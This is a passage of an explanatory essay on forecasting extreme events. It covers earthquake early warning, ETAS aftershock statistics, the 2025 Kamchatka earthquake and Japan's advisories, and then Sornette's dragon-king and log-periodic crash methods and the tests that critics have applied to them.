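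Other work from 2026 focuses more on how ruptures stop. *Critical slip distance on rough faults* (2026) proposes that a rupture begins on a tiny bump in the fault surface and has to slip farther to get past each larger bump. Measuring the fault's roughness, rather than the first seconds of shaking, might then show how much energy a rupture needs to keep going. PreventionWeb's *Seismic whiplash research shows what happens when earthquakes stop suddenly* describes signs of abrupt stopping in the 2023 earthquake in Turkey and Syria. These signs came from the edges of segments inside the rupture as well as from its end, so a stopping signal does not reliably mean the earthquake is over.

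### What this means for early warning

Early-warning systems detect the first waves near an earthquake's starting point and send an alert ahead of the slower, more damaging ones. Tripathy-Lang gives the example of an earthquake of about magnitude 8.7 whose rupture lasts about 160 seconds. If seismologists have to observe half the rupture, they would know the magnitude after about 80 seconds, but if Melgar and Hayes are right, they would know it after 15 seconds.

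The geophysicist Ross Stein told Tripathy-Lang that damaging surface waves travel about 40 km in 15 seconds. At that speed, they would reach a town 200 km from where the earthquake starts in about 75 seconds. The town would have about 60 seconds of warning if the magnitude were clear after 15 seconds, and none if it took 80 seconds to become clear.

A system does not have to wait for the final magnitude, however. Assume that the moment-rate curve is a symmetrical triangle, that all earthquakes grow alike until they peak, and that great earthquakes follow the Gutenberg–Richter law with *b* = 1:

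| Time since the start | Distance covered by damaging waves | Magnitude reached so far | Chance of ending at 8.7 or more, if still growing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 s | 13 km | 6.9 | 2% |
| 15 s | 40 km | 7.5 | 11% |
| 40 s | 107 km | 8.1 | 40% |
| 80 s | 213 km | 8.5 | 100% |

The chances in the first three rows are lower if the largest earthquakes are rarer than the law implies. Even so, after 15 seconds the rupture has already released as much moment as a magnitude 7.5 earthquake, enough to justify an alert over a wide area. The system can then extend the alert as the rupture grows. An operator who wants to warn a distant city sooner has to act on an 11 per cent chance, and most such alerts will be unnecessary there.

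The delay matters less for tsunami warnings, because the waves usually take many minutes to reach the coast. A wrong magnitude is a more serious problem, since it affects which coasts officials evacuate.

Using the 15-second sign would also require new equipment. Seismologists cannot yet calculate moment-rate curves during an earthquake, and most great ruptures are under the sea, where satellite positioning does not work. Melgar and Hayes suggested pressure sensors on the seabed, but most places lack the expensive cables needed to carry the readings to shore.

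Existing methods do not always perform as well as the half-duration limit allows. When Münchmeyer's group tested a neural network for early warning in 2021, its magnitude estimates for large earthquakes levelled off clearly below the limit in Chile and Italy, and slightly below it in Japan. The group attributed this to a shortage of large earthquakes in the training data.

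## Earthquake catalogues: what can be forecast as probabilities

Forecasters rely mainly on earlier earthquakes, because there is no shaking to analyse before a rupture begins. The most thoroughly tested forecasts use only a catalogue of the times, places and magnitudes of past earthquakes.

### Omori's law and the ETAS model

In 1894 the Japanese seismologist Fusakichi Omori found that the rate of aftershocks falls roughly in inverse proportion to the time since the main earthquake. After ten days, the daily number is about a tenth of what it was after one day.

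The ETAS model (epidemic-type aftershock sequence), which Yosihiko Ogata published in 1988, applies this rule to every earthquake. Each one raises the rate of later ones for a while, and those raise it in turn. Zhuang and Sornette give the rate at time *t* as

λ(*t*) = μ + Σ κ(*m*ᵢ) *g*(*t* − *t*ᵢ)

Here μ is the background rate due to the slow loading of faults, and the sum runs over all earlier earthquakes. The average number of aftershocks that an earthquake of magnitude *m* triggers directly is κ(*m*) = *A*e^(α(*m* − *m*₀)), where *m*₀ is the smallest magnitude counted. The function *g* spreads these aftershocks over time according to a version of Omori's law:

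*g*(*t*) = ((*p* − 1)/*c*) (1 + *t*/*c*)^(−*p*)

Suppose for illustration that *m*₀ is 3, *A* is 0.07, α is 2, *p* is 1.2 and *c* is 0.01 days. A magnitude 3 earthquake then directly triggers 0.07 aftershocks on average, and a magnitude 7 earthquake triggers about 210. Of these, 60 per cent occur within a day and 73 per cent within a week. If *b* is 1, earthquakes of all magnitudes directly trigger an average of 0.53 aftershocks each, which is below one, so sequences die out. The magnitude 7 earthquake has about 450 aftershocks in total, including those triggered by other aftershocks.

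The model gives each of these earthquakes a magnitude drawn independently from the same Gutenberg–Richter distribution. With *b* = 1, an earthquake of magnitude 3 or more has a 1 in 10,000 chance of reaching magnitude 7, whether it happens in a quiet year or an hour after a great earthquake. Past earthquakes therefore affect how many new ones start but not how large each one becomes, which is Bak's claim in statistical form. The same assumption would fail in the Manna model, where a fuller pile produces larger avalanches.

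### How a foreshock changes the odds

ETAS has no separate category for foreshocks. In the model, a foreshock is simply an earthquake that happens to trigger a larger one.

In the example, the magnitude 7 earthquake has about 450 aftershocks, each with a one in 10,000 chance of reaching magnitude 7. The chance that at least one does is about 4 per cent overall and roughly 3 per cent in the first week. If earthquakes of this size normally strike that stretch of fault once a century, the chance in an ordinary week is about 0.02 per cent. The first earthquake therefore makes another as large about 150 times as likely in the following week, but there is still about a 97 per cent chance that none occurs.

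The same numbers reproduce Båth's law, under which the largest aftershock is typically about 1.2 magnitude units smaller than the main earthquake. Zhuang and Sornette conclude that ETAS also accounts for most foreshocks, without a special preparatory process. Some studies have reported more foreshocks than ETAS implies, but Zhuang and Sornette suspect that these results depend on methodological choices, such as fitting the model to quiet periods, which makes the simulated clustering too weak.

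### Kamchatka, July 2025

Two earthquakes of nearly equal size struck the northern Pacific within four days in July 2025. The first, a magnitude 7.3, struck near Sand Point, Alaska, on 16 July. Two days later, the Alaska Earthquake Center wrote in *2025 M7.3 Sand Point Earthquake* (2025) that it was very unlikely to be a foreshock. The second, a magnitude 7.4, struck off Russia's Kamchatka Peninsula on 20 July. Based on magnitude alone, it was also very unlikely to be a foreshock, but a magnitude 8.8 earthquake followed nine days later.

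The number of aftershocks in Kamchatka was unusual. Dengler (2025), in *Not My Fault*, a newspaper column, counted 48 earthquakes between magnitude 5 and 6 in those nine days, nearly six times the average after a magnitude 7.4. With *b* = 1, one in 251 earthquakes of magnitude 5 or more reaches 7.4, and one in 6,310 reaches 8.8. We can therefore estimate how the odds depended on the aftershock count:

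| Situation | Chance of magnitude 7.4 or more in nine days | Chance of magnitude 8.8 or more in nine days |
|---|---|---|
| After a magnitude 7.4 with the average 8 aftershocks of magnitude 5 or more | 3% | 1 in 800 |
| After a magnitude 7.4 with 48 such aftershocks | 17% | 1 in 130 |

Dengler lists earlier Kamchatka earthquakes of about this size in 1737, 1841 and 1952. If one occurs every 96 years on average, the chance of another in an ordinary nine-day period is about 1 in 3,900. So the busy sequence raised the chance of a magnitude 8.8 earthquake about 30-fold, to a little under 1 per cent. This calculation uses hindsight, because nobody knew on 20 July how many aftershocks would follow. A taper at the largest magnitudes would also lower the chance.

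Mach, Si and colleagues (2026), in *Foreshock behaviors and mainshock rupture properties*, confirmed that the magnitude 7.4 earthquake had far more aftershocks than others above magnitude 7 in the region. They think that slow slip continued on the fault afterwards and eventually triggered the larger rupture. Dengler describes a similar case in California, where a magnitude 6.2 earthquake in 1992 was followed by a busy aftershock sequence and, two months later, by the Landers earthquake. She adds that aftershock rates vary widely after large earthquakes that turn out not to be foreshocks.

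Triantafyllou, Zavyalov and colleagues (2026) make a stronger claim in *Virtual Real-Time (VRT) forecasting of the Kamchatka 29 July 2025 mega earthquake*. They replayed the catalogue day by day, using only the data available up to each day, and report that the sequence was recognisable as foreshocks by 23 July. The signs included a falling *b*-value and activity moving towards the point where the earthquake would start. However, they already knew how the sequence ended when they designed the test, and a single sequence cannot show how often the same signs would raise a false alarm.

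After the magnitude 8.8 earthquake, the USGS forecast a 96 per cent chance of at least one aftershock of magnitude 6 or more in the following week, a 24 per cent chance of one of magnitude 7 or more, and a 2 per cent chance of one of magnitude 8 or more. The expected numbers of aftershocks were therefore about 3.2, 0.27 and 0.02. Each step in magnitude divides the number by a little more than ten, as the Gutenberg–Richter law requires. No aftershock reached magnitude 7 that week. The two largest, of magnitude 7.4 and 7.8, came in mid-September.

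### Whether magnitudes are independent

If the magnitudes of earthquakes in a sequence were correlated, a forecaster could predict something about the size of coming earthquakes as well as their number. An early test, Álvaro Corral's *Statistical Features of Earthquake Temporal Occurrence*, found that the size of one earthquake made no difference to the size of the next, worldwide or in southern California, unless the two were close together in time. Corral suspected that this exception came from gaps in the catalogues.

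Seismometers miss many small aftershocks because the shaking from the main earthquake drowns them out. *Self-similar aftershock rates* (2016) uses a standard formula for the smallest magnitude that a network can detect at a time *t*, in days, after an earthquake of magnitude *M*:

*m*_det = *M* − 4.5 − 0.75 log₁₀ *t*

Ten minutes after a magnitude 7 earthquake, the network misses most aftershocks below about magnitude 4.1. After a day, this limit has fallen to 2.5. If *b* is 1, the average recorded aftershock is about magnitude 4.6 at ten minutes and 2.9 after a day, although the real mix of sizes has not changed. The missing small aftershocks therefore make large earthquakes seem to be followed by other large ones.

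Researchers disagree over whether any correlation remains after correcting for this. *Magnitude Of Earthquakes Controls The Size Distribution Of Their Triggered Events* (2019) argues that the mix of aftershock sizes depends on the magnitude of the earthquake that triggered them. Zhuang and Sornette report that models with this dependence did better than standard ETAS in some tests on past data. But Petrillo and Zhuang questioned the correlation in *Verifying the magnitude dependence in earthquake occurrence* (2023). In a detailed catalogue of the 2016 earthquakes in central Italy, they found a significant correlation only when they included earthquakes too small for the network to record reliably.

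In 2024 Lippiello and colleagues tried to avoid the problem of missing earthquakes by comparing only pairs in which the second earthquake was larger, since the network is less likely to miss a larger one. They still found a correlation between magnitudes in California, and simulated ETAS catalogues with missing aftershocks did not reproduce it. Two groups then trained neural networks to test whether past earthquakes influence magnitude. In 2026 Zhan and colleagues found no influence in several Californian catalogues after correcting cautiously for missing earthquakes, while Berman and colleagues concluded that magnitudes do depend on earlier seismicity.

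*Earthquake magnitude dependence* (2026) suggests a more decisive test, checking whether aftershocks larger than the triggering earthquake become steadily rarer than the Gutenberg–Richter law implies. Poor detection alone could not explain this pattern. Large earthquakes are never harder to detect than small ones, so missing data can make large aftershocks look too common but never too rare. The proof does not cover every combination of missed earthquakes and errors in magnitude.

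Zhuang and Sornette disagree about whether the 2019 study corrected strictly enough for missing earthquakes, but they agree that a strong, practically useful dependence is unlikely and that a subtle one remains possible. Bak's claim therefore holds up well in the catalogues, at least approximately. However, these tests use only earlier magnitudes, and a catalogue does not record the stress on a fault, which might still affect the size of the next earthquake.

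### The *b*-value as a warning

A falling *b*-value would be a more useful departure from independence. It means large earthquakes make up a bigger share of the total, and some seismologists interpret a low value as a sign of high stress. If *b* fell from 1 to 0.8, the share of magnitude 3 earthquakes that reach magnitude 7 would rise from one in 10,000 to about one in 1,600. Such a fall would be the nearest equivalent in a catalogue to the warning that a high density of grains provides in the Manna model.

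In 2019 Laura Gulia and Stefan Wiemer proposed using the *b*-value to tell foreshocks from aftershocks while a sequence is under way. *b* tends to rise after an ordinary main earthquake, so a sharp fall might mean that a larger earthquake is coming.

Such a change is difficult to measure. The statistical error in *b* is roughly *b* divided by the square root of the number of earthquakes. With 100 earthquakes and a *b* of 1, the error is 0.1, so a drop of 10 per cent could easily be chance. Reducing the error in the difference between two periods to 0.05 would take about 800 earthquakes in each period. Catalogues also miss small aftershocks just after a large earthquake, which artificially lowers *b* when a forecaster most needs to know whether a drop is real.

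Later studies give reason to doubt that a fall in *b* can warn of a large earthquake. Marzocchi and colleagues showed in 2020 that incomplete catalogues can produce apparent changes in *b*, and that a link with the largest magnitude observed also biases estimates. In 2024 Lombardi found no significant changes in *b* in Italy after allowing properly for uncertainty. Zhuang and Sornette want the method tested on future earthquakes before anyone relies on it. *b* may really fall before some large earthquakes, but the published cases do not yet establish how often such a fall would give a correct warning.

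### Neural networks against ETAS

Seismologists usually score a forecast by the logarithm of the probability it assigned to what later happened. If one model's score is higher by 0.69 per earthquake, it typically assigned twice the probability to the actual events. Comparisons are fairest when modellers submit their forecasts in advance, as they do in the Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability, an international project. Zhuang and Sornette report that the best models there have nearly always been versions of ETAS.

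Neural networks have not yet reliably improved on ETAS, though they might find patterns it misses because they can learn from a catalogue without following a formula chosen in advance. *Scaling-law-informed neural point processes for earthquake sequence forecasting* (2026) cites a comparison across several catalogues, published the same year by Stockman and colleagues, in which purely neural models did not consistently beat ETAS. The paper proposes a hybrid that builds the known laws of aftershocks and magnitudes into the network.

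Some models appear to beat ETAS only because they are compared with a weak version of it. *Evaluating Neural Probabilistic Forecasts of Sparse Earthquake Counts* (2026) found that plain ETAS gave too little probability to unusually high numbers of earthquakes. The shortfall was a factor of 2.8 with a minimum magnitude of 3.0 and 8.3 with a minimum of 4.5. ETAS passed the test after the researchers added one parameter that lets the counts vary more widely. They also had to correct their first comparison, because they had fitted ETAS to a different version of the catalogue.

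### The largest earthquake a fault can produce

A catalogue of small earthquakes cannot show where the Gutenberg–Richter law stops, but the size of a fault can. Seismic moment is the stiffness of the rock times the area that slips times the average distance it slips:

*M*₀ = *G* × area × slip

and the magnitude is ⅔(log₁₀ *M*₀ − 9.1), with *M*₀ in newton metres. Take a fault 50 km long and 15 km deep, with a typical stiffness of 3 × 10¹⁰ pascals. If the whole fault slips 1.5 metres, the magnitude is about 7.0. To reach 8.8, it would have to slip nearly 900 metres at once. An earthquake that large needs a fault hundreds of kilometres long, so forecasters can rule it out in many places. The limit is less firm than it looks on a map, because ruptures can jump from one fault segment to another.

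For a whole region, seismologists usually prefer a gradual taper to a fixed maximum. A common version multiplies the power law by e^(−*M*₀/*M*c), where *M*c is a corner moment estimated from the data. Half a magnitude unit above the corner, the moment is 5.6 times *M*c, and earthquakes are nearly 300 times rarer than under the power law alone. Sornette and Sornette showed in 1999 that this is the most random distribution possible if the total moment released per year must be finite. The taper therefore limits the largest sizes without implying that great earthquakes begin differently from others.

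The theory of characteristic earthquakes holds that each segment of a fault tends to break in earthquakes of a characteristic size, at fairly regular intervals. Geologists proposed it in the 1980s after finding traces of repeated earthquakes of similar size along the San Andreas Fault in California and the Wasatch Fault in Utah. If the theory is right, the catalogue for a segment should contain more earthquakes of that size than the Gutenberg–Richter law implies. Kagan and Jackson looked for this excess and did not find it, and later work on the San Andreas Fault found quite irregular intervals. However, catalogues are a weak test of characteristic sizes because they cover short periods and often combine many faults, whose different characteristic sizes can together produce a Gutenberg–Richter law.

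Chebrov, Matveenko and colleagues (2026), in *The July 29, 2025 Kamchatka Earthquake, MW 8.9*, estimate that the rupture covered an area 580 km long and 180 km wide, roughly the same as in the magnitude 9.0 earthquake of 1952. The two earthquakes started only 88 km apart. That fits the idea of a preferred size, but the 73 years between them were much shorter than standard ideas about the seismic cycle suggest.

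The amount of slip in 2025 shows why the timing of great earthquakes is hard to predict. The plates off Kamchatka converge by roughly 8 cm a year, which adds up to a little under 6 metres in the 73 years since 1952. The USGS estimates that the fault slipped up to 9 metres in 2025, so some places must have released strain left over from before 1952. Yin, Allstadt and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid characterization of the 2025 Mw 8.8 Kamchatka, Russia earthquake*, also conclude that a great earthquake may not use up all the slip that has built up. A forecaster who assumes that it does will therefore sometimes declare a dangerous fault safe.

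Long-term forecasts were more successful at identifying the place. From 2001 the Russian seismologist S. A. Fedotov and colleagues named the coast between Avacha Bay and the southern tip of Kamchatka as the likeliest site of the next earthquake of magnitude 7.7 or more. A score based on past seismicity, which UC Davis describes as a measure of current risk, also put Kamchatka among the most dangerous regions in 2018. Kamchatka scored 70.4 per cent then and 74.6 per cent when John Rundle recalculated the score with 2025 data, but the eastern Aleutian Islands scored higher. Neither forecast indicated that the earthquake would happen in July 2025.

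### How agencies use the odds

After months of small earthquakes, a magnitude 6.3 earthquake killed about 300 people in the Italian city of L'Aquila in April 2009. The Italian government then set up an international commission on earthquake forecasting under Thomas Jordan. The commission reported in 2011 that it had found no reliable method for predicting individual large earthquakes, but it recommended that agencies regularly publish updated earthquake probabilities, a practice called operational earthquake forecasting.

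The Kamchatka branch of the Russian Expert Council for Earthquake Prediction still uses about 40 monitoring stations to search for precursors. In *The Kamchatka Earthquake of 2025, M8.8*, Chebrov writes that the branch's most important practical work is now to give the emergency services scenarios for how a crisis might develop, since a solution to earthquake prediction "remains distant".

Japan has gone furthest in turning small probabilities into public advice. Two days before the magnitude 9.0 earthquake of March 2011, a magnitude 7.2 earthquake struck nearby. In December 2022 the government introduced an advisory for the coasts facing the Japan and Kuril trenches, which it issues after any earthquake there of magnitude 7 or more. For the next week, the government asks people to be ready to leave quickly but does not order an evacuation. A separate system covers the Nankai Trough farther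 south, where the meteorological agency issued its first megaquake advisory in August 2024 after a magnitude 7.1 earthquake.

The government has issued the northern advisory twice, on 9 December 2025 after a magnitude 7.5 earthquake and on 20 April 2026 after a magnitude 7.7 earthquake. No earthquake of magnitude 8 or more followed within a week either time. With the illustrative ETAS numbers above, the chance of one was about 1 per cent each time. If that is typical, about 99 advisories in 100 will pass without one, so two weeks without one are no evidence that the estimate was wrong.

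The city of Rikuzentakata, on the coast that the 2011 tsunami struck, surveyed 1,000 adults after the second advisory, and 47 per cent replied. A local newspaper reported the results (菅野, 2026, *認知度は58％まで向上 北海道・三陸沖後発地震注意情報 市がアンケート結果公表*). Ninety per cent of respondents wanted the advisories to continue. About a third had checked their emergency supplies and a quarter had stayed ready to flee, but 31 per cent had done nothing in particular. Only six people used the shelter the city opened on the first night. The head of the city's disaster office expects people to get used to the advisories, and is watching whether checking their preparations or doing nothing becomes their habit.

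## Whether the largest events stand apart from the rest

Forecasts based on earthquake catalogues usually assume that small and large earthquakes belong to a single size distribution. The physicist Didier Sornette has argued for more than two decades that the most extreme events in many systems do not fit such a distribution. He thinks a separate mechanism causes these events and produces warning signs before them. His view is the best-known alternative to Bak's.

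### Pressure tanks

In the 2002 paper *Predictability of catastrophic events*, Sornette proposed that catastrophes are "outliers" that occur when damage amplifies itself across many scales. He accepted that nobody can forecast a complex system in detail, but thought it might be possible to forecast the few events that matter most.

His best example was the fibre-composite pressure tanks on the European Ariane rockets. As the pressure in a tank rises, tiny cracks form and give off faint sounds. The cracks multiply and begin to merge, and the sound energy rises faster and faster as failure approaches. Sornette's group and the company Aérospatiale fitted a curve to this rise, with the breaking stress as one of the unknowns. In tests on about 50 tanks, the fit estimated the breaking stress to within a few per cent, using sounds recorded up to 20 per cent below it. The method became a routine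 factory check.

This is a forecast of a very large event, but an easier one than those Bak had in mind. Engineers control the load, can test many similar tanks, and know that a tank will break completely if the pressure keeps rising, so they only have to work out when.

The amount of warning also depends on the material. The Japanese seismologist K. Mogi noticed in the early 1960s that uneven materials give more warning before they break than nearly perfect ones. Vasseur, Wadsworth and colleagues (2015), in *Heterogeneity*, tested this on synthetic samples containing different proportions of gas and found that forecasts became much more accurate as the samples became less uniform. Outside the laboratory, according to *Unified failure model for landslides, rockbursts, glaciers, and volcanoes*, forecasters have predicted only a limited number of such events, partly because damage comes in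 irregular bursts.

### Dragon-kings

Sornette (2009) named these outliers "dragon-kings" in *Dragon-Kings, Black Swans and the Prediction of Crises*. A dragon-king is much larger than the distribution of smaller events implies, and some additional mechanism has amplified it. "King" refers to royal fortunes, which can be far larger than the distribution of wealth among a king's subjects would suggest, and "dragon" refers to an animal unlike any other.

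Sornette gave six examples, including the final rupture of a material, epileptic seizures and the city of Paris, which is several times larger than the sizes of other French cities would suggest. In financial markets, he found dragon-kings by looking at drawdowns, which add up consecutive losses, because daily gains and losses on the Dow Jones index follow a power law without obvious outliers. If the market fell 10 per cent on one trading day in 1,000 and days were independent, three such falls in a row would happen once in a billion trading days, or about four million years. Yet markets around the world have had many crashes of that size in recent decades. On the Nasdaq index, about 99 per cent of drawdowns fitted one smooth curve, and the rest included well-known crashes.

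This is convincing evidence that large losses cluster, although clustering gives no warning before the first large loss. It is weaker evidence that crashes have a separate mechanism, because the smooth curve was a stretched exponential, which eventually falls much faster than a power law. A crash can therefore be far too large for that curve and still fit a power law.

### How to test for a power law and its outliers

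Anyone who claims to have found an outlier needs a reliable curve for the other events. Researchers often plotted frequency against size on logarithmic scales and drew a straight line through the points. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman showed in *Power-Law Distributions in Empirical Data* (2009) that this can give a badly wrong exponent, and proposed a better procedure:

1. Find the minimum size *x*_min above which a power law fits the data most closely.
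2. Estimate the exponent from the *n* events above that size. If the chance of exceeding size *x* falls as *x*^(−μ), the estimate is μ = *n* / Σ ln(*x*ᵢ/*x*_min), with an error of about μ/√*n*.
3. Simulate many data sets from the fitted law and fit each one in the same way. Reject the power law if fewer than 10 per cent of them fit worse than the real data.
4. Check whether another distribution, such as a lognormal, fits better.

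They applied this to 24 data sets that other researchers had thought followed power laws, and rejected a pure power law for seven, including a catalogue of Californian earthquakes. Passing the test means little when data are scarce, because a small sample rarely contradicts any smooth curve. In *Critical Truths About Power Laws* (2012), Stumpf and Porter suggested that a power law should hold over at least a factor of 100 in both size and frequency, and that researchers should have a mechanism to explain it.

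A single extreme event is weak evidence of a departure from a power law. If all events follow the law, the largest is a random draw from the part of the distribution above the second-largest, so the chance that it is at least *r* times as large as the second-largest is *r*^(−μ). For city sizes μ is close to 1, so in about one country in five the largest city should be at least five times the size of the next. The size of Paris is therefore not very surprising, especially since Sornette chose the city because it stood out. For earthquakes with *b* = 1, the largest should exceed the second-largest by at least one magnitude unit in one catalogue in ten.

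More large events make the test more informative. If a power law implies two events above some size and four occur, the probability of getting at least that many by chance is about 14 per cent. If it implies 10 events and 20 occur, the probability is about 0.3 per cent. Sornette and Ouillon (2012), in *Dragon-kings*, thought new tests had found clear evidence of dragon-kings in many systems, but conceded that scarce data make the field "very delicate and difficult".

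An event's position relative to the power law isn't enough to tell whether it could have been forecast. The breaking of a nearly perfect crystal is a clear outlier, but it happens all at once, with almost no smaller cracks beforehand to give warning. In the Manna model, avalanches beyond the cut-off are rarer than the power law implies, yet they are the easiest to forecast.

### The log-periodic method for market crashes

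Sornette's theory of crashes begins with traders who imitate one another. As imitation grows stronger, so does the chance that they will all sell at once. Investors will hold an asset despite this risk only if its price rises fast enough to compensate them. If *h*(*t*) is the chance of a crash per day and κ is the share of the price that a crash would wipe out, then

d(ln *P*)/d*t* = κ*h*(*t*)

The theory assumes that *h* rises ever faster towards a critical time *t*c, so the price does too. It also assumes that traders form a hierarchy of groups within groups, which adds oscillations to the rise. Sornette, Woodard and colleagues (2009), in *The Financial Bubble Experiment*, used this formula for the price before *t*c:

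ln *P* = *A* + *B*(*t*c − *t*)^α + *C*(*t*c − *t*)^α cos[ω ln(*t*c − *t*) + φ]

*A* is the logarithm of the price at *t*c. *B* is negative and sets the size of the rise, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how sharply the rise steepens at the end. *C*, ω and φ set the size, rhythm and starting point of the oscillations, which speed up as *t*c approaches. *Testing for financial crashes using the Log Periodic Power Law model* (Brée and Joseph, 2010) gives 6.36 as a typical value of ω. Each peak is then about 2.7 times closer to *t*c than the one before, so peaks might come 400, 149, 55 and 21 days before *t*c.

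Sornette's group scanned thousands of price series every week. For each series, they fitted the formula to many stretches of 110 to 1,500 days and kept only the fits with parameters in an accepted range. For one European bond index, they kept 11 of 619. They then used the fitting errors to generate ten artificial versions of the price history and fitted those as well. Each fit gave a value of *t*c. The forecast consisted of two date ranges, a narrow one covering the middle 60 per cent of these values and a wider one covering the middle 90 per cent.

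The forecast is for the end of a bubble, not necessarily a crash. Under the theory, a crash can come before *t*c, or the price may level off without one.

### Forecasts sealed in advance

Much of the early evidence came from fitting the formula to past crashes, such as those of 1929 and 1987. Johansen, Sornette and Ledoit (1999), in *Predicting Financial Crashes Using Discrete Scale Invariance*, reported that the pattern almost never appeared in about 100,000 years of simulated trading. This is evidence against one standard model of random prices, but it does not show how often the pattern appears in real markets without a crash.

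In November 2009 Sornette's group began a fairer test. The researchers wrote down their forecasts but published only a digital fingerprint of each file, which would reveal any later change. They released the files six months later, successes and failures alike:

| Asset | Narrow forecast window | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Brazilian share index | 27 October to 29 November 2009 | Growth stopped at about that time; an 11% fall came about two weeks after the wider window closed |
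| European corporate bonds | 27 October 2009 to 16 January 2010 | Growth had slowed one to two months before the forecast; the largest later fall was 0.7% |
| Gold | 5 November 2009 to 25 February 2010 | A 13% fall began in the window |
| Cotton | 31 December 2009 to 16 March 2010 | A 12% fall began in the window, but the price then rose again |

Sornette and his colleagues counted Brazil and gold as successes. They called cotton a partial success or failure, and suggested that they had found a "baby" bubble inside a larger one. They acknowledged that they had not defined success precisely in advance. This is a serious weakness, because a price that has been rising unusually fast will nearly always slow or fall eventually.

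In the larger third round, in November 2010, Woodard, Sornette and Fedorovsky (2010) gave end dates for 25 bubbles in *The Financial Bubble Experiment*. They later rated 15 of their own forecasts as good, five as neutral and three as bad, on a scale they called "somewhat subjective", and left two unscored. But at least 20 of the 25 assets had a major correction within three days of the last price used in the analysis, so the forecasts were mostly a test of one movement across world markets.

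The scores also do not show how well a forecaster with no skill would have done. If an asset has four notable corrections a year at random times, a two-month window will contain at least one about half the time.

*Mastering Uncertainty* (2025), a first-person defence of the dragon-king view, cites successful warnings before the 2006 peak in US house prices and before major falls in Chinese shares. These successes are hard to assess without knowing about the false alarms and missed crashes. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) more modestly proposes testing whether the log-periodic pattern, alongside several other indicators, helps predict falls in the prices of AI-related shares.

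### Why a good fit proves little

The formula has seven adjustable parameters, and the crash date is among the hardest to estimate from the data. Brée, Challet and Peirano (2010), in *Prediction accuracy and sloppiness of log-periodic functions*, showed this with 1,000 artificial price histories that followed the formula, plus noise like that before Hong Kong's 1987 crash. About 60 trading days before the end, the average estimate across the histories settled on the correct date. But a real forecaster has only one history, and the typical error for a single history was about half the time remaining. With 60 days to go, the 95 per cent range therefore ran from the present to about 120 days ahead. Real prices should be harder to forecast, because they may not follow the formula.

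Supporters of the method had claimed that all five bubbles it identified in the US S&P 500 between 1950 and 2008 came before well-known crashes. Brée and his co-authors counted 12 falls of more than 15 per cent within 12 weeks in that period, and only two followed one of the five bubbles. In Hong Kong, Brée and Joseph found that the method's parameters were in the accepted ranges before only seven of 11 crashes.

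Jeevanige, Ashrafi and Sudharshan (2026), in *When Is Log-Periodic Power-Law Analysis Useful for Predicting Network Collapse?*, fitted the log-periodic power-law formula to artificial data from a communications network. The formula accounted for more than 99 per cent of the variation even in smooth curves with no oscillations. They therefore proposed a stricter test that requires at least three full oscillations and statistical evidence that the oscillations improve the fit. The test detected all the log-periodic signals and gave no false positives in five kinds of control data.

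They also simulated 12 network collapses caused by overload, without building in any oscillations. The log-periodic method gave no reliable warning of any of them, but an ordinary machine-learning classifier, trained on other simulated collapses, gave early warning of all 12. The log-periodic method can therefore work when the pattern is present, but nobody has shown that real markets reliably produce that pattern before crashes.

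### Accelerating release before earthquakes

Sornette and others also looked for an accelerating curve before large earthquakes. They added up the square roots of the energies of smaller earthquakes nearby, a quantity called cumulative Benioff strain, and fitted

ε(*t*) = *A* + *B*(*t*c − *t*)^*m*

This curve has the same form as the price formula without its oscillations. A ratio *C* compares the curve's error with that of a straight line, and a value below 0.7 usually counts as acceleration. In 1998 David Bowman and colleagues reported acceleration before all eight Californian earthquakes of magnitude 6.5 or more since 1950. Sornette wrote in 2002 that the pattern was unlikely to be due to chance, at 99.5 per cent confidence, based on a comparison with random catalogues.

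Hardebeck, Felzer and Michael (2008), in *Improved tests reveal that the accelerating moment release hypothesis is statistically insignificant*, traced the result to the choice of data. For each earthquake, researchers had chosen the surrounding area, and apparently also the starting date, that gave the strongest acceleration. When Hardebeck and her co-authors automated this search, they tried 50 radii and every possible starting year, or about 2,100 combinations for the 1992 Landers earthquake.

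They then searched for the opposite pattern and found equally strong deceleration before all eight earthquakes. In the case of the 2004 Sumatra earthquake, the apparent trend depended on the period chosen, because two earthquakes of magnitude 7.9 had struck in June 2000. A period that ended soon after them seemed to show acceleration, while one that began just before them seemed to show deceleration.

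Hardebeck and her co-authors also ran the same search on artificial catalogues with no built-in acceleration. Catalogues with earthquakes at random times showed less acceleration than the real one, which helps explain why the original result had looked significant. Catalogues from the ETAS model showed about as much as the real one, because ordinary clustering can look like acceleration. The acceleration before the eight earthquakes was no longer significant when the researchers set the area and period by the rules Bowman's results implied, instead of searching for the best values.

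Guilhem, Bürgmann and colleagues (2013), in *Testing the accelerating moment release (AMR) hypothesis in areas of high stress*, searched southern California systematically and found no convincing link between accelerating activity and high calculated stress. They also report a defence of the hypothesis by the seismologist Arnaud Mignan, who found that a signal before the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake became significant only when he included earthquakes below magnitude 3.4, which Hardebeck's test had left out. Mignan also argued that acceleration may not happen before every large earthquake. If so, the hypothesis is harder to test, because a missing signal no longer counts against it.

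ETAS may still not explain all of the increase. *Increased earthquake rate prior to mainshocks* (2023) reports a greater rise in activity before large earthquakes than in ten simulated ETAS catalogues. *Seismic quiescence and activation prior to the 2025 M8.8 Kamchatka, Russia earthquake* (2025) uses a statistical threshold that accounts for the search for the date when activity changed, which is a useful safeguard. But if both a lull and a rise in activity count as warnings, forecasters need to know how often each occurs without a large earthquake.

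### Highly optimised tolerance

Large events can also be common because of how people design a system. In *Highly Optimized Tolerance* (1999), Jean Carlson and John Doyle showed how good design can produce a power law without self-organised criticality.

A forester has a fixed length of firebreak to share among many zones. Sparks land in zone *i* with probability *p*ᵢ, and a fire there burns an area of 1/*r*ᵢ, where *r*ᵢ is the amount of firebreak in that zone. To minimise the average area burned, Σ *p*ᵢ/*r*ᵢ, the forester should make *r*ᵢ proportional to √*p*ᵢ, because moving firebreak between zones then gives no further reduction. Fires in zone *i* therefore burn an area proportional to 1/√*p*ᵢ. If sparks are 100 times rarer in one zone than in another, its fires are ten times larger. This relation between rarity and size is a power law, and it arises because the best plan gives little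 protection against unlikely events.

In such a forest, Bak's conclusion about growth is wrong even though no fire is an outlier. Anyone with a map of the firebreaks can tell from where a fire starts how large it will be. The date of the next large fire is still unpredictable, because it depends on when a rare spark lands. The design is also fragile, because the worst fires become common if sparks start landing where the forester did not expect them.

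The theory suits power grids, managed forests and other systems that people have designed, and perhaps organisms shaped by evolution. It is much less likely to explain earthquakes, since nothing has optimised the Earth's crust to limit losses.

### Evidence that could decide between Sornette and Bak

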